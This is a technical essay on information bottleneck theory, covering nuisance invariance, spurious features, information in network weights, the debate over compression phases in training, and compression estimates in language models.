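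A nuisance can be defined partly by the label. In the colour example, one such nuisance is whether an image shows either a warm square or a cool heart. This is true of half the squares and half the hearts, so it is independent of shape. A representation of shape and warmth carries a full bit about this nuisance, as it does about warmth.

A minimal representation is invariant to all of these variables, so the unnamed ones matter only if the network still has surplus information. Suppose its representation of dSprites keeps the shape and one more bit. That bit could be whether the sprite is in the left half of the image, or whether the image's place in the shuffled list is odd. Either adds 1 bit to I(z;x), so the penalty is the same for both. The theorem limits how much nuisance information remains, but which part remains must depend on the architecture, the noise and the training procedure.

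### A background that predicts the label

The opposite problem arises when a factor that a person would call irrelevant doesn't meet the definition of a nuisance. Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The background then carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, so it isn't a nuisance, and the theorem doesn't guarantee invariance to it.

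This does no harm if the animal is always clearly visible, because the animal then determines the label and a minimal representation records only the animal. The representation still carries 0.53 bits of information about the background, as any sufficient representation must, but moving a cow from grass to sand wouldn't change the representation.

If the animal is hard to see, a sufficient representation has to use the background. Suppose the outline suggests the right animal 80% of the time and the background 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the background is right in 69% of cases. Discarding the background would lose information about the label, so the theory requires the network to keep it, even though it will mislead the network in a zoo.

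The worst case is a perfect correlation between the nuisance and the label. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, one code could record the animal's shape and another the background. Each carries 1 bit about the label and 1 bit about the input, so both are sufficient and minimal. The two codes always agree on these data, so no quantity that depends only on the joint distribution of code, input and label can distinguish them, including total correlation. They differ only on images that break the correlation, such as a cow on sand.

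Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, make this precise by comparing the training data with an ideal dataset that contains every combination of animal and background. They assume that the correct label for any image is the same in both. They prove that the minimal sufficient representation for the training data is a function of the one for the ideal dataset on the training images, but this may not hold across the whole ideal dataset. If the training data include every kind of image in the ideal dataset, however rarely, the two representations coincide.

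In theory, then, a few cows on sand are enough to favor a code for shape over a code for background, but in practice they may not be. If one animal in a thousand stands on the wrong background, a code for the background leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the label. The code for shape is better by just that amount, so a network may never switch to it if grass is easier to detect than cows.

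Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on sequences whose label, a digit from 0 to 9, followed from a rule about the whole sequence. In one version, every training sequence also contained a marked segment that revealed the label, so the rule and the segment each predicted the training labels perfectly. The network learned to use the segment. It scored 100% on new sequences with the segment and 10.26%, about chance, on sequences without it.

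Jaiswal and colleagues accept the same limitation for every method that works without labels for the unwanted factors, since the data cannot show that a predictive factor is biased without extra information. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) combine a bottleneck with the requirement that a predictor work in several environments, such as photographs from different places. They prove that, for linear classification with suitable limits on how the data may shift, the bottleneck fixes important failures of the invariance requirement when the stable features contain all the information about the label.

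A bottleneck alone had little effect on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Sevetlidis found that a probe could still identify the background from the representation with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 88.7% after ordinary training. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 54.5% with the bottleneck and 59.0% with ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs.

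### Information Dropout and the β-VAE

Achille and Soatto connected this theory to autoencoders in an earlier paper, *Information Dropout* (2016). The method multiplies each activation of a layer by random noise, and the network learns how much noise to use for each input. The loss is the usual classification error plus β times a KL term. For ReLU activations, this term is −log α(x) plus a constant, where α(x) sets the amount of noise. The loss therefore penalizes precise activations, as it does in a VAE. If the noise can only be zero or a fixed constant, the layer is ordinary dropout.

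Because the network can adjust the noise to the image, it can block information from one place and let it through from another. Achille and Soatto trained such a network on images of a digit among 21 distracting fragments. At low β, information about both the digit and the fragments passed through the layers. At higher β, the network dropped the fragments as soon as a layer took in enough of the image to distinguish them from the digit, and a map of the KL term alone was enough to locate the digit. In another test, they covered part of each CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit. As β rose, a second network became less accurate at identifying the digit from the representation, while classification of the photograph improved.

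Since an invertible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, the information bottleneck cannot single out particular coordinates, so Achille and Soatto add a penalty on total correlation. They prove that the KL term already includes this penalty if its prior has independent coordinates and is adjusted during training. The best such prior is the product of the marginals, and the average KL term then equals I(z;x) + TC(z). Chen and colleagues later used the same decomposition for the β-VAE, with an additional term for the mismatch between the prior and the marginals. That term is zero here because the prior matches the marginals.

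If the task is to reconstruct the input, so that y = x, the classification error becomes the reconstruction error and the loss becomes that of a β-VAE, which is the standard VAE when β = 1. Achille and Soatto reached this form at about the same time as Higgins and colleagues. The usual Bayesian derivation of the VAE gives β = 1, whereas in the information bottleneck β can be chosen freely to set the trade-off between accuracy and compression.

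The theorem about nuisances does not apply here, because the label is now the image itself. A nuisance must be independent of the label, so no part of the image can be a nuisance, and a sufficient representation has to keep everything in the image. If a β-VAE drops the orientation of a sprite, its representation is no longer sufficient, and the theorem assumes sufficiency.

The exact trade-off doesn't explain what a β-VAE keeps either. With y = x and a finite set of images, the information bottleneck loss is

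H(x|z) + βI(z;x) = H(x) − (1 − β)I(z;x).

The best representation keeps all information about the input when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1, while at β = 1 every representation is equally good. A β-VAE at β = 4 keeps some factors only because its decoder is limited. So although the two theories share a loss function, the proof that a classifier ignores nuisances gives no reason to expect a β-VAE to find separate factors.

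## Achille and Soatto on how information in the weights limits the representation

A minimal representation is invariant to nuisances, but most people train classifiers with cross-entropy, which has no penalty on I(z;x). Cross-entropy is the sum of −log q(y|x) over training examples, where q(y|x) is the probability the network gives the correct label. Achille and Soatto argue that a limit on I(z;x) can come from the network's weights instead. They conclude that the less information the weights contain about the training set, the less the representation can carry about a new image.

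### What the weights record

The trained weights w depend on the training set D and on random choices made during training, such as the starting point and the order of the examples. The information in the weights, I(w;D), is how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about which dataset produced them. It is zero if the weights are the same for every dataset. If the weights store only one label, chosen at random from ten classes, it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The number of weights is a poor measure of this information, because many weights in a large network can change without affecting its predictions.

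A network has to record something in order to learn. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the process that generates the data. What the weights need to know about θ stays below a fixed limit however many examples there are, but memorising labels takes an amount that grows in proportion to the number of examples. Achille and Soatto find both kinds of information in the cross-entropy loss. With x and y now standing for all the training inputs and labels,

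cross-entropy = H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + E KL(p(y|x,w) ‖ q(y|x,w)) − I(y;w|x,θ).

1. H(y|x,θ) is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true process.
2. I(θ;y|x,w) is what the labels could still teach about θ beyond what the weights have captured.
3. The KL term is the gap between the network's predictions and the best predictions its weights allow.
4. I(y;w|x,θ) is what the weights record about these particular labels beyond what θ explains.

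The first, second and fourth terms add up to H(y|x,w), because H(y|x,w,θ) appears in both mutual information terms and cancels. The KL term is the difference between this entropy and the cross-entropy.

Only the fourth term lowers the loss, and it does so when the network memorises labels. Suppose 10,000 images have random labels from ten classes. The first term is then about 23,000 nats and the next two can't be negative, so the network can reach zero loss only by memorising that much information about the labels.

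Adding the fourth term back to the loss would remove this reward, but nobody can compute it without knowing θ. Achille and Soatto therefore penalise a larger quantity:

L = cross-entropy + βI(w;D).

This is an information bottleneck with the weights in place of the representation and the training set in place of the input. In 1993, Hinton and Van Camp suggested penalising the information in the weights, but at the time there was no efficient way to do it.

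### Noisy weights and flat minima

Computing I(w;D) exactly requires knowing the weights that training would produce on every other possible dataset. Achille and Soatto replace it with the KL divergence between the distribution of weights after training and a fixed distribution with independent weights. Averaged over datasets, this divergence is never less than I(w;D).

They make each weight noisy by multiplying its learned value ŵᵢ by a random number εᵢ, whose logarithm is Gaussian with mean −αᵢ/2 and variance αᵢ. The average of εᵢ is 1, and training chooses αᵢ as well as ŵᵢ. The fixed distribution is log-uniform, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. The penalty then becomes

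Ĩ(w;D) = −½ Σ log αᵢ + C.

The constant C is arbitrary because a log-uniform distribution over all sizes has infinite total probability. Only differences in Ĩ are meaningful. For example, reducing αᵢ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 1.15 nats to Ĩ.

The best amount of noise depends on how much it harms the predictions. If noise of variance αᵢ adds aᵢαᵢ to the loss, the best choice is αᵢ = β/(2aᵢ), just as for a latent coordinate in the simplified β-VAE model. The coefficient aᵢ is proportional to ŵᵢ² times the curvature of the loss along that weight. At a flat minimum the curvature is small, so the best noise level is higher and the weights hold less information. Making the minimum ten times flatter in every direction reduces the information by 1.15 nats per weight. But low information does not imply flatness, so the theory is compatible with the sharp minima that Dinh and colleagues constructed in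 2017, which generalise well.

The same loss also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error on new data for predictors with random weights. Using a theorem by McAllester, Achille and Soatto show that for N training examples and any λ above ½, the expected test error is at most

[cross-entropy + λ L_max KL] / [N(1 − 1/(2λ))],

where L_max is the largest possible loss on one example, the KL term compares the trained weights with a distribution fixed in advance, and both terms are averages over datasets. With λ = 1, N = 50,000, no training error and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound is 0.2 L_max. Such a number needs a proper fixed distribution, though. With the log-uniform one the divergence is infinite, so in Achille and Soatto's own model the theorem supports the form of the penalty but guarantees nothing about test error.

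### Random labels

Memorising a random label from ten classes lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30 nats and adds at least that much to the information in the weights. A network should therefore memorise random labels only if β is below 1, whatever its architecture or the size of the dataset.

Achille and Soatto tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. For various dataset sizes, a small AlexNet fitted the random labels at low β but abruptly failed to fit them near β = 1. With 10,000 examples, a network made only of convolutions and a residual network also went from complete memorisation to failure at similar values of β, somewhat below 1. With real labels, the network still learned without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

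They also measured the information needed to fit 30,000 examples as they randomised more of the labels. Fully random labels took about 3 nats more per example than real ones, a difference in which the arbitrary constant cancels. The excess over 2.30 nats is plausible, since Ĩ is an upper bound. At 3 nats per label, memorising would stop being worthwhile at β of about 0.77, which roughly fits the early transitions.

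These results show that Ĩ is a sensible measure of memorisation. It also predicts test error better than the number of weights does. Test error levelled off as the all-convolutional network grew wider, but varying β gave the classic curve, in which the network underfits when its weights hold too little information and overfits when they hold too much.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, found a similar pattern with a different estimate of the information in the weights. Their estimate measures how far the weights have moved from a reference point, with movement counting for more in directions that affect the loss more strongly. It rose as they corrupted more CIFAR-10 labels. On handwritten digits, it fell as they widened a two-layer network, even though the overall size of the weights grew. It also followed the gap between training and test accuracy.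 When they penalised the information directly, a VGG network reached 80.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.0% with ordinary training and 79.0% with dropout.

### From noisy weights to a noisy representation

To connect the weights to the representation, Achille and Soatto consider a single layer z = Wx in which every weight has the same noise parameter α. For a given input, each coordinate zᵢ is a sum of many noisy products. Its noise is independent of the noise in the other coordinates because each coordinate has its own weights. This gives

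I(z;x) + TC(z) = Σ I(zᵢ;x).

So the sum of information and total correlation is simply what the coordinates would carry about the input if we counted each one separately.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, average zero, and are numerous enough for zᵢ to be nearly Gaussian. Let s be the variance zᵢ would have without noise. The noise in the weights has variance e^α − 1 relative to their squared values, so it adds about (e^α − 1)s, for a total of e^α s. The information in a Gaussian signal with Gaussian noise is half the logarithm of total variance over noise variance, so each coordinate carries

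g(α) = ½ log[e^α/(e^α − 1)] = −½ log(1 − e^(−α)).

| α | Typical noise, relative to the weight | Information per weight, −½ log α | Information per coordinate, g(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.30 | 2.31 |

(All information is in nats, with the arbitrary constant C set to zero.)

When the noise is small, the two measures are nearly equal, so reducing the information each weight contains about the training set by one nat also reduces the information each coordinate of the representation contains about a new input by about one nat. The theory depends on this link between past and future data.

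The published statement contains two slips, neither of which changes the direction of the effect. The first is the claim that g is strictly increasing in α. The formula decreases in α, as the table shows, and g increases with the information in the weights, as the argument requires. The appendix restates the formula without its minus sign, which would make the information negative, but the proof there arrives at the correct expression. The second slip is a missing factor of two in the exponent for α. Proposition 4.1 gives −½ log α nats per weight, so α should be exp(−2Ĩ/dim W), where dim W is the number of weights, but Proposition 5.2 has exp(−Ĩ/dim W). At 1.15 nats per weight, the printed formula gives 0.65 nats per coordinate instead of 1.18.

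### How far the bound reaches

Proposition 5.2 states that the sum per coordinate lies between g(α) and g(α) plus a small correction. The appendix proves only the upper limit. The lower limit holds only if the inputs average zero, which the proposition doesn't require. For instance, if every input were constant, the layer would carry no information and have no total correlation, so the sum would be zero, but the lower limit at α = 1 is g(1) = 0.23.

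The upper limit depends on the inputs being uncorrelated. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs that are always equal, all +1 or all −1, and 100 equal weights with α = 1. The noise is larger than each weight, but it mostly averages out over the sum, so the output reveals the sign almost perfectly and carries 0.69 nats, three times g(1). This is a serious restriction because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and so are many units inside a network.

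Convolutional layers raise another difficulty because they reuse each weight at every position in the image, so noise in one weight disturbs many coordinates at once. The coordinates are then dependent even for a fixed input, and the sum can exceed the information they carry separately.

For a deep network, Achille and Soatto combine the bound with the data processing inequality:

I(z_L;x) ≤ minₖ dim(zₖ)[g(αₖ) + 1].

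A single layer with noisy weights can therefore limit how much information every later layer contains about the input. But g is never negative, so this bound can't fall below the number of coordinates in the narrowest layer. For a layer of 192 units, the bound is at least 192 nats, while a ten-class label takes only 2.30. The bound is a reason to expect less information in the representation when the weights hold less, as in the experiment with squares on handwritten digits, but it can't show that a network is close to minimal.

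### Whether lower information disentangles

Achille and Soatto conclude that lowering the information in the weights automatically improves both invariance and disentanglement, which they define as low total correlation, TC(z). But their one-layer result limits only the sum of I(z;x) and TC(z), and one term can rise while the sum falls.

In a layer that meets all the assumptions, two coordinates are independent if their rows of learned weights are perpendicular and equally long. If the rows are identical, the coordinates are noisy copies of each other, with correlation e^(−α).

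| Rows of weights | α | I(z;x) | TC(z) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.1 | 2.35 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Identical | 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 2.35 |
| Identical | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.71 |

A network that moved from the first line to the third would have less information in its weights and a lower sum, but its total correlation would rise from 0 to 0.55 nats. Such a move may be unlikely because copies waste capacity, but copies might also help by averaging out noise in something the label depends on. The bound does force total correlation towards zero in the extreme case, when the weights are so noisy that the representation carries almost no information.

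The gap is wider for deep networks, because the multi-layer result covers only I(z_L;x). Later layers cannot gain information about the input, by the data processing inequality, but they can still make their coordinates more dependent by copying or mixing earlier ones. None of the paper's experiments measures the total correlation of a trained network.

Even zero total correlation would not determine which independent variables the coordinates represent, since rotating the two perpendicular rows by 45 degrees leaves the first line of the table unchanged. In a VAE, the decoder geometry helps determine whether the model learns the original or the rotated axes, but the bound includes nothing similar. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect that limiting the information in the weights leads to invariance, but very little reason to expect coordinates that match factors a person would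 name.

### Networks with fixed weights

Most trained networks have no noise in their weights at inference. The representation is then a deterministic function of the input, so for continuous inputs I(z;x) is usually infinite. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) addresses this problem by using noise only to measure information.

The paper defines the information in the weights by a trade-off. One chooses a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and then a distribution Q around the trained weights that minimises

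average loss under Q + β KL(Q‖P).

The divergence at the optimum is the information in the weights at level β. If P is the average of Q over all datasets, its expected value is the mutual information I(w;D). If P and Q are Gaussian, the divergence depends mainly on the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. Unlike I(w;D), F can be estimated from a single trained network, and it approximates the curvature of the loss when the network is well trained.

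Achille and colleagues then define the *effective information* in a layer's activations as the mutual information between the input and the activations computed after adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The noise has covariance βF⁻¹, so the weights that matter least to the predictions get the most noise. Because this noise barely affects the predictions, they can't depend on any detail of the input that it removes.

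For example, suppose a unit outputs x + b, where x is a standard Gaussian input and b is a trained offset. With β = 0.01 and a Fisher information of 1 for b, the noise has variance 0.01 and the effective information is 2.31 nats. If the Fisher information is 0.01, the noise has variance 1 and the effective information falls to 0.35 nats. In both cases, anyone who knows b can recover x exactly from the unit's actual output.

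The paper's main result is that lower Fisher information in the weights means less effective information in the activations. Its formula for this effective information assumes that the activations almost determine the input. For the unit above, the formula gives ½ ln(F/β). This is 2.30 nats in the first case, which is close to the true value, but 0 in the second. With still lower Fisher information it becomes negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The approximation therefore fails just when a network would be close to invariant, although it gets the direction of the effect right.

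Effective invariance is also a weaker property than I(z;n) = 0. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that one can often reconstruct an image from a classifier's last layer, and that the network need not discard surplus information. A second network given the same activations may still recover the nuisance. The new result also doesn't cover total correlation, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about disentanglement.

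### Whether ordinary training lowers the information

This matters for ordinary classifiers only if training keeps the information low without an explicit penalty. Achille and colleagues propose that stochastic gradient descent does this. It estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima, especially with small batches or a high learning rate. The escape-time formula in the 2019 paper assumes equal noise in all directions, which real training doesn't have, so they rely on later extensions and on experiments. After 30 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had much lower Fisher information when trained with smaller batches. Its Fisher information was also lower when they trained it on fewer classes.

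Fisher information can fall without I(w;D) falling by a similar amount. In a one-parameter toy problem, smaller batches reduced both, but I(w;D) was about 4 nats while the Gaussian version of the measure was between 4,000 and 5,000. The authors also note that nobody had formally connected the noise assumed in the theory with the noise of stochastic gradient descent.

The information in the weights can also fall during training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tracked the Fisher information of a network learning CIFAR-10. It rose quickly at first, then fell while test accuracy was still slowly improving. Blurring the training images for the first 40 to 60 epochs or longer made the final error up to three times as high, however long the network then trained on sharp images. The Fisher information also stayed higher in the network that had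 started on blurred images, which Achille and colleagues attribute to memorising labels case by case. They suggest that the forgetting phase is critical for invariance and disentanglement, but this suggestion rests on the earlier theory. Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with four activation functions, followed in some runs by a second rise as the network began to overfit.

Part of the fall may reflect growing confidence. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the Fisher information about the network's output score is p(1 − p). It drops from 0.09 to about 0.01 as p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, even if the network has lost no information. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, similarly warn that large weights can make a minimum of the cross-entropy loss look deceptively flat.

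They therefore derived their own link between flatness and representations using squared error. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a change in those weights can have the same effect as a small change in the input. If the output changes little when the weights change, it also changes little when the input changes, provided the weights are not too large relative to the input. So flatness limits how sensitive the output is to small input changes, and how much volume a small region of inputs can occupy after passing through the network.

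In experiments, sensitivity and sharpness fell together during training. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, flatter models were generally less sensitive, with some clusters of exceptions. Sharpness was more closely related to these measures of compression than to the gap between training and test performance. This supports part of Achille and Soatto's account without relying on their noise model. But the result concerns small changes to the input, and moving an object across an image is a large change. Flatness also did not determine how many directions of input change still affected the output. Chen and colleagues could not bound that number, and it varied unpredictably late in training. A flat minimum can therefore make a network less sensitive overall without making it specifically insensitive to a nuisance such as lighting.

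For some systems, Achille and Soatto no longer recommend keeping the information in the weights low. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), they consider agents that reason about new problems and can check their answers, for example by running a program's tests. Such an agent could in principle find every solution by brute force, so the benefit of training is speed. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution. An agent should therefore retain as much about its training data as it can, because a fact that was irrelevant to the training task may help with a later one. The earlier theorems still apply to a classifier with one fixed task, where the nuisances are known from the start.

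## Whether trained networks discard information about their inputs

Achille and Soatto's account of invariance applies to an ordinary classifier only if training removes information that isn't needed to predict the label. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that networks discard this information in a second phase that takes up most of training. The dispute that followed was mainly about how to measure information inside a network.

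### Fitting, then compression

The task in the 2017 experiments was to predict a yes-or-no label from 12 binary inputs, which have 4,096 equally likely patterns. These patterns form 64 groups under rotation, and the label depended only on a quantity that rotation leaves unchanged. The small network had layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. Its units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1.

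To estimate I(z;x), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. A layer of five units then has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible cells. Because the network has no noise, the binned information about the input equals the entropy of the cells, which can be computed by counting how many patterns land in each one. The estimate ranges from zero, when all patterns share one cell, to 12 bits, when each pattern has its own. Counting separately for each label gives the information about the label.

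Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted information about the input against information about the label over the course of training, averaged over 50 runs. Both rose at first, then the information about the input fell slowly while the information about the label stayed high. The change came at roughly epoch 350, when the average gradient became small compared with its variation between examples. They argued that from then on gradient descent mostly adds random noise to the weights, and that this noise removes information that isn't needed to predict the label. They also credited this compression for the network's accuracy on new data. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the 2017 paper doesn't rigorously derive the link between noise and compression.

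Even taken at face value, the result concerned only the total information the network kept about its input. A network that ignored rotation would discard a lot of information, but a fall in the total doesn't show that the network discarded information about rotation.

### The activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. The estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of estimator.

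Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation could occur separately. They trained a linear network on the noisy outputs of another linear network, which let them compute the information exactly after adding a little noise to the hidden layer. The network generalised well without compressing. When they matched its size to the number of examples, it overfitted badly, but its information followed the same rising curve. Conversely, a tanh network that overfitted after training on only 30% of the patterns compressed much like one trained on 85%.

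The experiments also did not support the proposed cause of compression, the sampling noise in stochastic gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step and so has no sampling noise, gave almost the same curves as the stochastic version. The average gradient fell relative to its variation in all the networks, including those that never compressed.

These experiments show that not all networks go through a compression phase late in training. The survey *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that they don't rule out compression altogether.

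### What binning measures

A single tanh unit shows a deeper problem with the estimates. Suppose four images are equally likely, and a feature has the values −1.5 and −0.5 for two squares, and 0.5 and 1.5 for two hearts. The unit multiplies the feature by a weight and applies tanh. The table shows the unit as its weight grows during training, with information about the image in bits.

| Weight | Outputs | Exact information | With 5 bins | With 200 bins |
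|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.05, ±0.15 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | ±0.96, ±1.00 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With five bins, the measured information rises and then falls, as in the 2017 experiments. The true information never changes, because the four outputs are different at every stage and so the output always identifies the image exactly. The measured information falls from 2 bits to 1 because a large weight pushes the outputs for both hearts towards 1 and those for both squares towards −1, so each pair shares a bin. With finer bins, it does not fall.

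A ReLU unit with the same weights outputs zero for both squares, so it loses information and carries only 1.5 bits. As the weights grow, its binned information, with bins of the same width, rises from 0 to 1.5 bits and stays there, because the outputs for the two hearts move further apart. The binned estimate therefore shows compression in the unit that keeps all the information, but not in the ReLU unit, which loses some.

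With continuous inputs, the exact value of I(z;x) is usually infinite, since every further decimal place of the output adds about 3.3 bits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem by Amjad and Geiger that I(z;x) is infinite in every layer for almost all weights if the input distribution has a suitable continuous part and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing. This version doesn't cover ReLU, which is not strictly increasing. With a finite set of inputs, the information is almost always constant, as in the table.

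Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) confirmed this on the original task in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. When they shrank the bins to a width of 0.0001, the estimate stayed near 8.3 nats (ln 4,096), the full information in the input, in every hidden layer for almost all of training.

Binned information doesn't obey the data processing inequality either. A second tanh unit that multiplies the first row's outputs by 10 produces almost exactly the second row's outputs, so the binned information rises from 0 bits to 2 from one layer to the next. Achille and Soatto's argument that later layers can only lose information about a nuisance therefore doesn't apply to these estimates.

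Adding noise to measure the information makes it finite, but the resulting value is arbitrary. Suppose a linear unit outputs wx, where x is a standard Gaussian variable, and the measurement adds noise of variance 0.01. The information is 2.3 nats for w = 1 and 4.6 nats for w = 10. If the next layer divides by 10 in the second case, the two networks compute the same function. The effective information of Achille and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it uses the loss to set the noise for each weight.

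### Noisy networks and clustering

One reply is to make noise part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit's output, which made I(z;x) finite and dependent on the weights. With noise of about 0.01 in a tanh network, accuracy and representations were close to those of an ordinary network. Using an estimator with proven accuracy, they found that information about the input did fall during training.

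The cause was clustering. The representations of inputs with the same label moved closer together, so the noise blurred them. In the toy example, the two hearts are 0.44 apart when the weight is 1 and 0.036 apart when it is 4. Noise of 0.1 would leave them distinguishable in the first case but hardly in the second. Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks without noise also cluster inputs by label, and that the binned estimates track this clustering. The 2017 experiments had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the representation, but not a change in its information.

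Clustering, like the effective invariance of Achille and colleagues, is a weaker condition than I(z;n) = 0, because a later layer can magnify the small gap between the two hearts and separate them. The binned estimate also doesn't show which differences between images have shrunk.

Another reply, *How does information bottleneck help deep learning?* (Kawaguchi et al., 2023), derives bounds on generalisation error that involve the mutual information between representation and input. Such a bound is compatible with the counterexamples because it can guarantee that a network generalises when this information is low without implying that it fails when the information is high. The bound gives no guarantee when the information is infinite, and it doesn't distinguish between factors of variation.

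### Irrelevant inputs and the total

In one experiment, Saxe and colleagues divided the inputs into those that mattered for the task and those that didn't. The hidden layer's information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, while its total information about the input rose. The fall happened during fitting, not in a later compression phase. A network without a compression phase may therefore still discard information about irrelevant inputs, so a rise in total information is not evidence against the kind of invariance that Achille and Soatto predict.

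A network's total information about its input can rise while its information about an irrelevant factor falls. Suppose a unit outputs ar + 0.1s plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.01, where r is relevant, s is irrelevant, and both are independent standard Gaussian variables. As training raises a from 0.1 to 1, the total information rises from 0.55 to 2.31 nats, and the information about s falls from 0.20 to 0.005. The weight on s has not changed, so a change in s still moves the output as much as before, but the larger variation from r makes s harder to infer from the output. Showing that a network ignores a factor therefore also requires varying that factor while holding the others fixed.

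### A bottleneck based on synergy

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed the quantity being measured to one based on synergy, the information that several variables carry only in combination. For example, suppose an output is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it.

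They replace I(z;x) with a complexity term computed from the input features and the network's predictions, giving more weight to predictions that match the label. For each feature, they add the information it carries alone to the information all the other features carry together, then average these sums over the features and divide by two. The term is low when the predictions depend on combinations that include every feature. They argue that such networks generalise better, and across ResNets of eight depths, more synergy between images and random augmentations was associated with a smaller generalisation gap (a correlation of −0.79).

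With this measure, Westphal and colleagues found the two phases for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the usual measure showed compression only for tanh. The new term also fell during training in ResNets on CIFAR-10, though the smallest network had no clearly separate phases. The team still estimates information by binning, and for the ResNets it also had to reduce each image to 50 numbers first.

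This complexity term doesn't involve the hidden layers, so a fall in it doesn't mean that a hidden layer has discarded anything. It also doesn't mean that the predictions contain less information about the input. For example, suppose two networks each receive two random bits and make perfect predictions. One copies the first bit, and the other outputs whether the bits differ. Both outputs carry 1 bit of information about the input, but the complexity term is 0.5 bits for the first network and zero for the second. The first network gets the worse value even though it ignores one factor, the second bit, while the other network's output changes whenever either bit alone changes.

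### Language models as lossy compression

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers followed three sizes of OLMo2, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and compared finished models from several other families. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the input x is the text so far and the target y is the text that follows.

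The 2017 method would need far too much memory for models of this size. Conklin and colleagues use a softer form of binning:

1. Scale each hidden vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions, and turn the similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1.
3. Average the shares over all the vectors in a layer and compute the entropy of the result, which is high when the vectors point in many directions.
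4. Compute the same entropy separately for each current token, and subtract the weighted average of these entropies from the total. The difference is the estimated information about the current token.

Repeating the last step with the next token gives the information about the target. The estimates are averaged over layers and come from 10,000 samples of web text. The analysis is also repeated with longer stretches of text, up to four tokens.

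In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the target first rose, and then information about the input slowly fell for most of training. In the 7-billion model, the second phase began as the prediction loss started to level off. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but then oscillated, without lasting compression. In Pythia, another model family, the 1.4-billion model compressed, while the 6.9-billion model was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that to compress, a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data, and that the larger Pythia model had seen too little text. Some large transformers therefore go through both phases, but, as with small networks, not all of them do.

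They then compared 47 finished models on the average of six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the following token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

Better models had a higher ratio, which Conklin and colleagues treat as closeness to optimal compression. But these are correlations among models that also differ in data and training methods, so they don't show that compression improves performance. The ratio also didn't predict how well a model follows instructions (0.07). The amount of information in the hidden vectors about whether people preferred or rejected a response did predict this to some extent (0.39).

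Like ordinary binning, the estimator can fall because representations cluster, even if no information is lost. It ignores the lengths of vectors and is barely affected by small differences in direction. Conklin and colleagues accept that they aren't measuring the true entropy, and use the estimates only for comparisons on the same data. The two phases reappeared with 50 reference directions and on two other datasets.

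A representation can also have a high ratio without being minimal sufficient. On their normalised scale, no finished model's information about the current token exceeded 0.15, but the input and target share about 0.7 in the largest case they could compute. By this measure, the representations are far from sufficient, and Achille and Soatto's theorem about nuisances applies only to sufficient ones.

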